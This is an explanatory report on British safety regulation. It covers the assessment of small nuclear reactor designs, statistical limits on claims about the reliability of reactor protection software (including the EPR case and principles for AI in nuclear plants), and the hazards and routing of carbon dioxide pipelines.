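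The company also compared the 532 codes and standards behind the design with those used in Britain and Europe. It judged about half acceptable without further justification and another fifth acceptable with some justification. It judged the remaining 30% probably not acceptable, but most of these were local building regulations from North America. The main engineering codes count as good practice in Britain, so the vendor could rely on established standards for most of the reactor's parts even though the reactor as a whole was new.

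GE Hitachi acknowledged that its procedures did not yet mention ALARP explicitly, that it had not formally compared options in the British way, and that its risk results were preliminary. In January 2025 it planned to define numerical targets during Step 2. When ONR assessed a revised safety case from July 2025, it still found only a commitment to consider in future how such targets would support the ALARP argument.

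The Office for Nuclear Regulation reached a favourable conclusion on the BWRX-300 in December 2025. Its *Generic Design Assessment Step 2 Statement for the BWRX-300* (2025) records no fundamental shortfall that would prevent construction. It also notes that most of the fault analysis covered only a reactor running at power, and that the vendor had generally left British requirements to a later project. These gaps did not rule out a favourable conclusion because Step 2 looks for reasons to stop and does not establish that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

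Some of ONR's confidence came from work abroad. Regulators in the United States and Canada were assessing the same reactor, and Ontario's electricity company already had a licence to build one. Where the British submission lacked detail, ONR could sometimes see that the vendor was already producing the missing analysis for Canada. This saves effort, but the British safety case will still need that evidence before anyone builds the reactor in Britain.

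GE Hitachi kept the design fixed throughout the assessment and listed possible changes for later. ONR warned that if the vendor waited for a British site, the design might by then be too mature to improve without significant cost and delay. This is a weakness in a two-step assessment, because postponing the search for improvements makes them more expensive and so easier for the vendor to refuse. Earlier assessments did lead to hardware changes. In the first round, the vendors of the EPR, a large French reactor, added a hard-wired backup because the regulators would not accept such heavy reliance on computers to protect the reactor.

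### How long assessments take

ONR has accepted four designs after full assessments, which took between four and ten years. Only the EPR has gone on to construction in Britain.

| Design | Start | End or latest recorded stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 2007 | 2012 | Design accepted |
| AP1000 | 2007 | 2017, after a pause of several years | Design accepted |
| UK ABWR | 2013 | 2017 | Design accepted |
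| UK HPR1000 | 2017 | 2022 | Design accepted |
| BWRX-300 | January 2024 | December 2025 | Statement after Step 2, with no plans for Step 3 |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | 2022 | In Step 3 in December 2025, after completing Step 2 in 2024 | None recorded by then |
| Holtec SMR-300 | 2023 | In Step 2 in December 2025, with completion of that step planned for 2026 | None recorded by then |

The two GDA steps for the BWRX-300 ran from 25 January 2024 to 11 December 2025, according to the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales' *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR fundamental assessment* (2025). This was slightly less than the 24 months the vendor had proposed.

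Rolls-Royce SMR was still developing and testing parts of its design in late 2026. In November its contractor Skanska completed a demonstrator of the bearings that would isolate the plant from earthquakes (World Nuclear News, *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR*, 2026). Such bearings can help a vendor use one standard design on sites with different ground conditions, but the safety case must also justify their performance.

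### Water-cooled and advanced reactors

All the designs in the table use ordinary water as a coolant. Even the small ones are largely scaled-down or simplified versions of existing power stations, so their vendors can use existing pressure vessel codes, accident analysis methods and decades of fuel data. Regulators can also reuse their earlier assessments. ONR had already assessed the UK ABWR, a predecessor of the BWRX-300, so it did not repeat that work where the two designs were the same or very similar. It concentrated on the new features, such as the isolation condensers and an unusual method of building the containment from steel plates and concrete.

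ONR uses the term "advanced modular reactors" for designs with novel coolants or fuels. One is the Xe-100, from the American company X-energy. Ministers told the regulators to begin assessing it in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). The reactor uses helium as its coolant, and its fuel is made of tiny coated particles packed into balls of graphite. The coatings are meant to hold in radioactive material even when the fuel becomes very hot. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on how well a factory makes millions of particles and how they behave after years in a reactor, and codes written for water-cooled reactors barely cover either subject.

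Britain has long experience of gas-cooled reactors. Two of them operate at Hartlepool, where X-energy and the energy company Centrica want to build up to 12 Xe-100s. That experience may help in understanding how graphite ages, but the existing reactors are cooled by carbon dioxide and use a different fuel. In a station with 12 reactors, an accident in one might also affect the others. ONR would not issue a full acceptance based on a single reactor module if the vendor had left out interactions between modules that could affect safety.

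The government has moved faster on the project than the safety assessment can. It endorsed the Hartlepool plans on 3 December 2026 (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Next generation nuclear project endorsed*, 2026), less than three months after the regulators received their instructions. Patel (2026), in *X-energy and Centrica Secure First UK Advanced Nuclear Pipeline Endorsement*, describes this as an endorsement in principle that opens talks on financing. The developers could therefore negotiate with the government for months or years before they know which changes the regulators will want.

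### The dispute over proportionality

In November 2025, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed dropping the gross disproportion test, arguing that the industry and its regulators applied ALARP too heavily. Spending several times what a safety improvement is worth can make nuclear power more expensive without making anyone noticeably safer.

Safety is also a reason to limit design changes. Each change that a British regulator obtains makes the plant less like those already operating elsewhere, so their record becomes weaker evidence about its safety. A new valve may reduce one risk but introduce an unfamiliar fault. A vendor that builds the same design everywhere can learn from every plant, which is one reason GE Hitachi wants as few national variations as possible.

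The government's own principles from the same month give preference to established good practice, which should reduce the number of elaborate calculations for familiar equipment. They help much less with the Xe-100's fuel or a new cooling system, because a vendor may have no established practice to follow.

ONR's guidance addresses part of the criticism. ONR tells inspectors to look for an overall balance of safety instead of satisfying every principle separately, and warns that "blind adherence" to a standard in one area can cause harm in another. It also states that one of its aims in working with foreign regulators is to prevent unnecessary design changes. ONR says that timescales depend largely on the vendor, and that the largest risk to completing an assessment is late or poor documents. The ten years for the AP1000, for example, include several years when the assessment was paused.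 But the written guidance does not show how cautious inspectors are in practice, or how much vendors add to a design because they expect an objection.

Critics of a weaker test can argue that the word "gross" matters when the risk is uncertain. In the earlier example of a £1 million safety measure, a disproportion factor of 10 put the threshold for buying it at one accident in 36,000 years, which fell inside the engineers' range of estimates. If "proportionate" meant only that the cost must not exceed the benefit, the threshold would be one accident in 3,600 years. The engineers' entire range is below that frequency, so the company could refuse the measure without learning anything more about the risk. Such uncertainty is greatest for new reactors, so a change meant to remove waste from familiar projects could have its largest effect on them.

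The government has chosen to define gross disproportion rather than drop it, and its wider reforms have moved slowly. *What changes are needed to help rollout of advanced nuclear technologies* (Pipe, 2026) reports that industry figures at a meeting in London in June still saw several barriers to advanced reactors.

The government now aims to complete its overhaul by the end of 2027 and to cut design assessments to two years (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*). ONR's indicative time for all three steps is four years. In 2024 it thought that a full assessment could be shortened by at most half, and only for a mature design that a well-established foreign regulator had already assessed, so two years is its best case. The BWRX-300 took almost two years to complete the first two steps, even though it had a long line of predecessors and two foreign regulators were also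 reviewing it.

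## Reactor protection software whose failure rate cannot be measured

A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. In modern plants, computers do much of this work. An operator can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail, but failure records are much less useful for software. British regulators instead accept evidence of how carefully the developers built the software, and the findings of independent specialists who examine and test the finished product. Even when both are good, the regulators limit how reliable an operator may claim the software to be.

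### Why failure records are of little use

Simple hardware fails mostly at random, because parts wear out or break. If one pump in 100 fails to start, two pumps will seldom fail together unless something affects both, so an engineer can make the system more reliable by adding a spare.

Software does not wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA) points out that its faults are there from the beginning. A program fails when the plant produces a combination of readings that leads to a faulty instruction, and the failures look random only because the readings are. The failure rate therefore depends on the environment the program runs in. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warned that nobody knew how to predict software's reliability in one environment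 from tests in another.

A spare computer running the same program is less useful than a spare pump, because both computers may receive the same readings and fail in the same way. Engineers also cannot rely on safety margins in software as they do in structures, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, but a program that handles an extreme reading may fail on an ordinary one.

### How many tests a claim needs

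Developers can still test a protection system by simulating accidents and checking that it responds correctly each time. They do this to establish an upper limit on its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed.

Call that limit p, and the number of tests n. If the tests are independent, a system that fails with probability p will pass all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse system is even less likely to do so. The operator can have confidence C that the true figure is below p once (1 − p)ⁿ has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

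n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes ln(0.01) / ln(0.9999), or about 46,000, tests without a failure. A system no better than 1 in 10,000 would have at least a 99% chance of failing one or more of them.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
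|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. If each simulated accident took ten minutes, a single test rig would have to run continuously for about 320 days to complete 46,000 tests, and for almost nine years to complete 460,000.

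The formula is valid only under strict conditions, which ONR sets out in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The developers must pick the simulated accidents at random, in proportion to how often each kind would occur in the real plant. Every test must start with the system in the same state and configured as it will be in use. The developers also need a dependable way of knowing the right response to each test, which ONR says can be hard to create. Passing the tests is no evidence that the system would handle a type of accident nobody has thought of.

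After even one failure in testing, the developers must correct the fault and test the new version, and they cannot simply carry over the earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini observed that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program, so only a long run without failures can restore confidence in it.

### Claims that testing cannot reach

Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to aircraft controls, where the target may be a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a test of one copy would run for more than a million years on average before the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

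They also considered whether developers could reach the target sooner by removing faults as they appeared and projecting the trend forward. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Early fixes improve a program quickly because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each one takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

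Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, supporting the same extreme claim would take only 16 days of testing. A reactor protection system has some of this advantage, because real accidents are rare and engineers can simulate thousands of them. However, Butler and Finelli warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, so the real saving would be much smaller. ONR adds that this kind of testing does not work for systems that control a plant continuously.

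Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different method, Bayesian statistics, which combines what an observer believed beforehand with what the tests show. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be much more confident than that, the observer must have had good reason to trust the program before the test.

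They then examined what such a reason might be:

- **A good record of development.** If a company's methods have produced ten successful programs out of ten, and nothing else is known about them, the chance that the next will succeed is 11/12. One failure in 12 is far too many for a safety system. The calculation also assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity.
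- **Several versions by different teams.** In experiments, this improved reliability by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a program matches its formal specification, but the specification may describe the real plant wrongly.

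Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. In 1993 they concluded that nobody could validate the highest levels of reliability in complex software.

### Production excellence and independent checks

ONR uses all these kinds of evidence but allows only a moderate claim. Its approach has two parts. Both must be sound, but extra strength in one may reduce what ONR expects of the other.

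The first part is "production excellence", which means high quality at every stage from the specification to the installed system. Developers should follow current software standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check that it meets its specification. Tests after installation should show that it works with the rest of the plant.

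If the development process had weaknesses, the operator must compensate with extra work aimed at them. This work cannot also count towards the second part of the case. For example, if the operator used a tool to search the source code for errors because the original records were poor, the independent checkers should use a different tool.

The second part consists of "independent confidence building measures". A team independent of the suppliers examines the final software, how it was made and the whole testing programme, preferably with methods the suppliers did not use. The team usually does static analysis, which means looking for faults in the code without running it. It may also run the statistical tests described above, which ONR highly recommends. The team works on the finished product because checks on an earlier version might miss faults introduced later.

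If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must correct them and also investigate how they got through the development process, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

This second part can be difficult when the operator buys a device off the shelf, because the manufacturer may refuse to release the source code. ONR then expects the operator to show that it made reasonable efforts to get the code and that it had no reasonably practicable alternative. More generally, the operator has to explain why any further work to build confidence in the system would not be reasonably practicable.

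None of this produces a failure rate the way a pump's records do. ONR accepts that the case for software should rest mainly on engineering evidence, supported by numbers where available. It therefore takes a good deal of judgement to infer from the developers' use of the strictest standard that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He thinks measurement will not be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. He argues that a company that only follows the standard may therefore miss risk reductions that measurement would have revealed. On this view, software can have well-established good practice and still need a separate ALARP argument.

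### The limit for one computer and the need for a different backup

Without this two-part evidence, ONR normally lets an operator assume only that a computer-based system will fail about three times in ten when it is needed. With the best evidence, the lowest probability of failure on demand that an operator can claim for any single system is 1 in 10,000. For less important classes of system, the limits are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. ONR says advances in software engineering could one day justify a figure lower than 1 in 10,000, and it scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026.

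Some reactor accidents require much more protection than that. At Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating nuclear power station, the designers needed the protection systems as a whole to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. They combined a computerised primary system, typically credited with 1 failure in 1,000 demands, with a simple hardware system credited with 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two figures gives 1 in 10 million.

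Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. ONR considers it still an open question how to demonstrate this for two complex computers, despite a good deal of research. It therefore expects the backup to be simple hardware when the required reliability exceeds the limit for one computer. An operator may argue for two different computer systems as a special case, but must then examine everything that could make both fail together.

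Hardware's main advantage here is that it can be simple. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a hardware system as complicated as the software it replaced could be just as hard to validate.

### The EPR

The EPR tested these limits in the first round of Generic Design Assessment. Its designers, the electricity company EDF and the reactor manufacturer AREVA, planned to protect it with two computer-based systems. They claimed a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 for the main one and 1 in 10,000 for the backup. Together these figures implied that protection would fail once in a billion demands, 100 times less often than was claimed for Sizewell B.

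In April 2009 the regulator, then part of HSE, formally objected in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*. It expected the designers to find the two figures "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The first was beyond the normal limit for any computer. The second, for the backup, was at the limit for the highest class of system, but the backup belonged to a lower class and, as far as HSE knew, its makers had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems. EDF and AREVA had little room to claim less reliability, because the estimated risk would then have been close to or above the highest level that HSE would normally tolerate.

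HSE also called the arrangement "overly complex". The same company had originally developed both systems, and they had many connections to each other. Less important systems could send commands to the main protection system, whereas British practice was usually to let information flow only out of it.

HSE pointed to a possible solution in Finland, where an EPR under construction at Olkiluoto already had a hardware backup. One example did not establish good practice, but it was strong evidence that fitting a backup was reasonably practicable. The designers would have found it hard to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

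The Finnish regulator had first raised questions in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*, and the French regulator did so in October 2009. The three regulators then published a shared position, which was unusual. HSE, ASN and STUK's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) says the original design did not comply with the principle that safety systems should be independent of the systems that run the plant. If the two are connected, the fault that causes an accident may also disable the protection against it. The regulators accepted that each country might adopt a different solution.

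AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety. The regulators' complaint was about the design's independence, and they had not found a fault that would cause an accident. They did not need to find one, because the burden of proof is on the dutyholder.

HSE let the assessment continue while the designers worked on the problem. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records that EDF and AREVA added a Non-Computerised Safety System, which uses different technology from both computers. It can act automatically, and operators can use it to keep the plant safe for the long term. The designers reduced their claims to 1 in 10,000 for the main computer system and 1 in 100 for its computerised backup. They also made network communication from the main system one-way and gave operators displays and manual controls of the highest safety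 class.

The extra system was not completely independent of the two computer systems. It shared some of their sensors, and all three used the same signal-processing equipment, some of which was computer-based. A fault in this shared equipment could have affected every layer of protection. ONR raised this as a further issue, and the designers proposed using different types of signal-processing equipment.

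EDF and AREVA also disagreed with ONR about the amount of testing. ONR expected 50,000 statistical tests of the main protection system on representative hardware, while the companies committed to at least 5,000 and offered to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator. By the formula above, 5,000 tests without a failure would give only 39% confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000. To keep 99% confidence, the companies would have had to weaken the claim to about 1 in 1,100.

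ONR asked for an analysis of how many tests were reasonably practicable given the project's timetable. It later accepted the designers' plans as sufficient to close the issue, and required the operator to carry out the tests before raising the reactor's power. The ALARP test therefore also applied to the evidence, because more tests would give more confidence but take more time and money.

The difficulty arose partly because the designers were unfamiliar with the British approach. ONR noted that they had not initially known about independent confidence building measures. In March 2011, almost two years after HSE's objection, EDF and AREVA added to their safety report a section on the two-part approach (EDF and AREVA, 2012).

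### Machine learning in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have much less good practice to draw on for machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data. In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It is a set of principles, and the regulators stress that it is neither guidance nor a list of requirements.

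The regulators wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Existing standards for nuclear AI did not give enough assurance where a failure would have serious consequences, and the regulators thought agreement on new standards was unlikely in the near future.

Machine learning weakens both parts of the approach used for conventional software. Independent checkers can read a conventional program's source code, but a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training. The regulators said that nobody could yet explain clearly how a network's outputs relate to its inputs. They also considered such systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

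That last judgement goes further than the arithmetic supports. If a network never changes and its developers know what demands it will face, 46,000 realistic tests without a failure support the same claim as they would for any other program. These conditions often do not hold. Some AI systems continue to learn, which makes earlier test results out of date, and conditions in a plant can drift away from those in the training data. The regulators gave the example of a camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building, which could perform quite differently if an operator reused it in a room full of safety equipment.

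The regulators' suggested fallback resembles HSE's sequence for plants that good practice only partly covers. For an AI system that advises control room staff, the operator would start with the standards for control rooms and safety software, and add measures where these do not fit. Often the best measure is a simple conventional system alongside the AI. It might block any output outside a safe range, or take over if the AI fails. The safety case can then depend mainly on the conventional system, much as the EPR's came to depend partly on its non-computerised backup. The regulators thought using AI would be very hard to justify where no conventional system could prevent severe consequences.

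Human supervision is a less dependable backup. People may stop checking an AI system that is usually right, and some systems act too quickly for anyone to check. The regulators therefore classify uses by how much harm a failure could cause and how independently the AI acts. They are more open to AI where it removes a larger danger, for example by handling radioactive material so workers receive a lower dose.

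Even an apparently minor use of AI can affect safety. In another of their examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop may require the reactor to shut down. If this doubles the demands on the protection system, the system will on average fail twice as often, even though its software hasn't changed.

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that its rules were generally flexible enough to accommodate AI, though some areas needed clarification. This is compatible with the joint paper, because rules can permit a technology before anyone knows how to produce the evidence they require. By November 2026 the NRC was also working with French and German organisations on a method for using language-processing AI in regulators' own work. The American part of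 the project uses the AI to classify and analyse reports of events at nuclear plants, while experts still make the judgements.

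## Carbon dioxide pipelines and the argument from a similar hazard

Carbon capture projects collect carbon dioxide from power stations, cement works and other large sources, and store it in rock deep under the seabed. Most need pipelines. When British companies began planning these pipelines in the 2000s, the national codes did not cover carbon dioxide in the compressed form the companies wanted to transport, and British engineers had little experience of it.

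Britain already had a large network of high-pressure natural gas pipelines, with a design code dating from 1977 and a long operating record. Companies and regulators therefore used natural gas as a reference hazard, a well-understood hazard whose controls or level of risk help people judge a new one. They started from the natural gas rules and looked for how carbon dioxide behaves differently. This saves a lot of work, but any difference they miss leaves a gap in the safety case.

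### What happens when a pipe breaks

Carbon dioxide does not burn, so a broken pipe cannot cause the intense fire that makes natural gas pipelines dangerous. But it harms people in other ways, some of them at greater distances than a natural gas fire does.

An operator can move more carbon dioxide through a pipe by compressing it until it is nearly as dense as a liquid, which engineers call dense phase. HSE's *Regulatory proposals for Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore hydrogen production*, a 2025 consultation, gives pressures of 130 bar for dense phase and 30 bar for gas, where one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure. If a dense-phase pipe ruptures, the pressure drops suddenly, and the contents boil violently and become very cold. According to HSE's *Major hazard potential of carbon capture utilisation and storage*, this can throw debris, make metal brittle and form a cold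 cloud that stays close to the ground and reduces visibility. Carbon dioxide is about one and a half times as heavy as air even when warm, so the cloud can flow downhill and collect in hollows, whereas natural gas is lighter than air and tends to rise.

A crack can also run further along a carbon dioxide pipeline than along a natural gas pipeline. In a natural gas pipeline, the pressure falls as gas escapes, and the crack stops if the drop in pressure travels along the pipe faster than the crack does. Dense-phase carbon dioxide loses pressure quickly until it starts to boil. The pressure then stays nearly constant while the carbon dioxide boils, which can keep driving the crack forward. Small amounts of nitrogen, hydrogen, oxygen or argon change the pressure at which boiling starts, so the designer needs to know how pure the carbon dioxide will be before choosing the thickness and toughness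 of the steel.

Purity also matters for corrosion. Carbon dioxide and water form carbonic acid, which attacks ordinary carbon steel. Other impurities may do more damage than the acid, according to HSE's *Guidance on conveying carbon dioxide in pipelines*. These impurities can also weaken the rubbery seals in valves. A pipeline that serves several factories may carry a different mixture in each section, and HSE expects the operator to design each section for its own mixture.

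Carbon dioxide is itself toxic, so the common description of it as an asphyxiant, a gas that suffocates by displacing oxygen, understates the danger. Air that contains 10% carbon dioxide still has nearly 19% oxygen, compared with 21% normally, and most healthy people would hardly notice that reduction. But *Carbon dioxide*, a toxicity summary from the CDC, the American public health agency, cites evidence that a few minutes at 7% to 10% carbon dioxide causes unconsciousness. An operator who modelled only the loss of oxygen would draw the danger area far too small.

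### The toxic load

For some poisonous gases, the harm depends on the concentration multiplied by the time, so breathing half the concentration for twice as long does the same damage. For others, a short exposure to a high concentration is much worse than a long exposure to a low one. HSE covers both with one formula:

toxic load = cⁿ × t

Here c is the concentration in parts per million, t is the time in minutes, and n is a number that toxicologists estimate for each gas. It is 1 for methyl isocyanate and 2 for sulphur dioxide. HSE uses 8 for carbon dioxide.

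HSE sets two thresholds for toxic exposure. At the lower one, the "specified level of toxicity", almost everyone is in severe distress, many need medical attention and the most vulnerable may die. At the higher one, the "significant likelihood of death", about half of those exposed die. For carbon dioxide the thresholds are 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁴¹. Dividing a threshold by the exposure time and taking the eighth root gives the concentration that reaches that threshold in that time.

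| Time exposed | Concentration for the lower threshold | Concentration for the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| 5 minutes | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| 10 minutes | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| 30 minutes | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 60 minutes | 6.3% | 8.4% |

The higher threshold is ten times the lower one, but a carbon dioxide concentration only a third higher is enough to reach it. Small errors in predicted concentration therefore cause large errors in the predicted toxic load. If the true concentration is 10% above the prediction, the toxic load is 1.1⁸, or 2.1, times as large as predicted. The same error would increase the toxic load by only 10% for methyl isocyanate and 21% for sulphur dioxide. If a computer model predicts a carbon dioxide concentration of 7.9% and the true figure is 10.5%, ten minutes in the cloud would kill about half the people predicted to reach only the lower threshold.

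Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose the concentration is 12% for five minutes and 4% for the next five, which averages 8%. The toxic load is almost 13 times that of a steady 8% over the same ten minutes, and it exceeds the higher threshold.

An advantage of the steep formula is that it gives a mapped danger zone a fairly sharp edge, because the concentration that causes serious harm varies little with exposure time, from 10.5% for one minute to 6.3% for an hour. If the concentration halves whenever the distance doubles, a 10% error in concentration moves the edge by only about 10%. The eighth power makes it hard to predict what would happen to a particular person near the edge, but the map as a whole still has some value. A larger problem is whether the model correctly predicts the cloud's direction and how long it stays on the ground.

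The formula is itself uncertain. At a meeting on carbon dioxide toxicity in September 2025, HSE (2025) called the supporting data complicated and said that high and low concentrations might need separate models, but that there were too few data for these. Animals can survive more than 30% carbon dioxide, so experiments on them are a poor guide to how the gas affects people. HSE saw little or no benefit in further exposure studies and had no plans to revise the thresholds.

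### The comparison with natural gas

HSE first used the natural gas comparison to decide which law should apply. *The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996* place general duties on every pipeline operator and extra duties on the operators of "major accident hazard pipelines", which carry fluids that the regulations list as dangerous. A natural gas pipeline at 8 bar is a major accident hazard pipeline, but the regulations did not list carbon dioxide.

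Earlier research had suggested that a carbon dioxide leak could affect a large enough area to justify listing the substance, but had not established how likely people were to be harmed. HSE's *Comparison of risks from carbon dioxide and natural gas pipelines* used commercial release-modelling software to address that question. It calculated the risk from each substance in a pipeline with the characteristics of a typical natural gas pipeline.

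HSE reported the results in its *Consultation on Amendments to the Pipeline Safety Regulations 1996*, opened in December 2009. Carbon dioxide at 16 and 33 bar posed a risk comparable to that of natural gas at 8 bar. Lowering the carbon dioxide pressure to 8 bar reduced the risk only marginally, so HSE found little technical reason to exempt low-pressure pipelines. It acknowledged that it had modelled only one set of pipeline characteristics, and that a smaller pipeline at 8 bar might not pose a significant risk.

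The pipeline operators' association (UKOPA, 2010) objected that it was unjustified to list carbon dioxide gas at all pressures, because gas-phase transport was a low-risk use of familiar technology and a failure would have "serious but localised effects".

Both sides were arguing about carbon dioxide as a gas, but most of the uncertainty concerned its dense phase. The pressures in HSE's consultation are well below carbon dioxide's critical pressure of about 74 bar. HSE nevertheless cites the same research in its pipeline guidance to conclude that a dense-phase or supercritical release poses a risk similar to that of a release from a high-pressure natural gas pipeline. The consultation's results only weakly support that conclusion, because a release at 130 bar boils, freezes and spreads in ways that a release of gas at 33 bar does not.

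HSE also published Harper's *Assessment of the major hazard potential of carbon dioxide (CO2)* in June 2011. HSE later summarised the paper in two different ways, citing it in the 2025 consultation for the hazard of carbon dioxide as a gas and in April 2026 for releases at or above the critical pressure. On either summary, HSE had concluded by 2011 that a very large release could cause a major accident.

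This kind of comparison can show that two hazards belong under the same regime, but not whether the operator could reasonably do more. Comparing a new reactor with its predecessors has the same limit.

### Using models that nobody has fully validated

In its pipeline guidance, HSE advises that until detailed standards become available, operators making an ALARP argument should use "sound engineering and empirical evidence" to support probabilistic models that are unvalidated or only partly validated. An operator may therefore calculate the risk with such a model, but needs other reasons to trust the result.

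Sound engineering here means choosing steel that stops a running crack, controlling the water content, and selecting seals that withstand the impurities. These measures do some good even if the calculated accident frequency is wrong. Empirical evidence means experiments and operating records. HSE expects operators to calculate the outflow from a broken pipe using models that experiments have validated for carbon dioxide, and suggests detailed airflow simulations where a pipeline passes through a workplace or a populated area. American oil companies have injected carbon dioxide into oilfields, but HSE warns that this experience has produced much less reliability data than oil and gas pipelines have.

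HSE thus ranks the evidence much as ONR does for reactor software, where the case rests mainly on engineering, with numbers as support. HSE's approach also has a similar weakness, because it does not specify how many experiments are enough, how close they must be to the real pipeline, or how large an error it would accept. Because the toxic load depends on the eighth power of concentration, a model that is within 20% of the measured concentrations could still give a dose that is wrong by a factor of four.

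Several research programmes set out to supply the missing evidence. The European project CO2PipeHaz studied the consequences of pipeline failures, and CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the project's main intended impact as the safe commercial deployment of carbon capture. National Grid, which was then planning a pipeline in Yorkshire, ran the COOLTRANS programme. Its engineers first reviewed the British gas industry's research from the 1970s and 1980s, which had been done to write the natural gas code. They then studied dense-phase carbon dioxide to justify safe operation and produce requirements for a new code. National Grid was therefore borrowing the gas industry's method of creating good practice as well as its rules.

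The work is unfinished. According to the carbon capture industry's trade association (CCSA, 2025), a three-year project called Skylark began studying carbon dioxide releases in April 2025. Oil and gas companies and a government grant fund the project, and HSE is among those carrying it out. In April 2026 HSE still named release modelling, separation distances and pipeline design as gaps in knowledge that operators must continue to address, and it warned that natural gas standards "may not always be sufficient".

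### Choosing a route through Yorkshire

National Grid used the comparison with natural gas to plan a carbon dioxide pipeline, but also noticed where the comparison does not hold. The pipeline was meant to carry dense-phase carbon dioxide from a large industrial site to a storage site off the Yorkshire coast, and later to connect other sources in the region. *Routeing of Dense Phase CO2 Pipelines in the UK* (Cooper, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) explains how the company's engineers decided how far the pipe should be from people.

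Under PD 8010, the British code for pipelines on land, engineers normally answer this by calculating individual risk. They find the distance from the pipe at which someone who was always there would have a 10 in a million chance each year of receiving a dangerous dose, and keep occupied buildings further away. They then count the people living between the pipe and the distance at which the chance falls to 0.3 in a million.

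The method gave no useful answer for carbon dioxide. Dense-phase pipes need thick walls, and the engineers' model predicted that thick-walled pipes would rarely fail. The calculated risk did not reach 10 in a million at any distance, so the method, taken literally, set no minimum distance. Yet a rupture in bad weather could send a toxic cloud a long way.

The engineers therefore calculated societal risk, which accounts for how many people one accident could harm. They compared two pipelines 914 millimetres in diameter, one carrying natural gas at 85 bar and the other carrying carbon dioxide at 150 bar. For each, they assumed that nobody lived within a certain distance of the pipe and that 2.5 people per hectare lived beyond it. The figures below are for one kilometre of pipe.

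| Distance to the nearest people | Natural gas | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 1 casualty in about 50,000 years | 1 casualty in about 140,000 years |
| 400 metres | Less than 1 casualty in 100 million years | 1 casualty in just under 200,000 years |

At 200 metres, the carbon dioxide pipeline appears to pose about a third of the risk of the natural gas pipeline, but at 400 metres it poses more than 500 times the risk. Heat from burning gas fades quickly with distance, so moving a natural gas pipeline from 200 to 400 metres away removes almost all the remaining risk. For carbon dioxide, the same move removes only about 30%. A company that copied the natural gas distances would have spent money on a precaution that did little, and might have overlooked a town further downwind.

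Cooper and colleagues describe a screening method that avoids a full calculation for every possible route. It sets a limit of one expected casualty in 10,000 years for each kilometre of pipe, and divides this equally among villages, small towns, cities and isolated houses. The method assumes a population density for each type of settlement, which engineers use to work out how far away the pipe must be. They must treat neighbouring settlements as one if the gap between them is too small, so a designer cannot pass the test by dividing a town into smaller parts.

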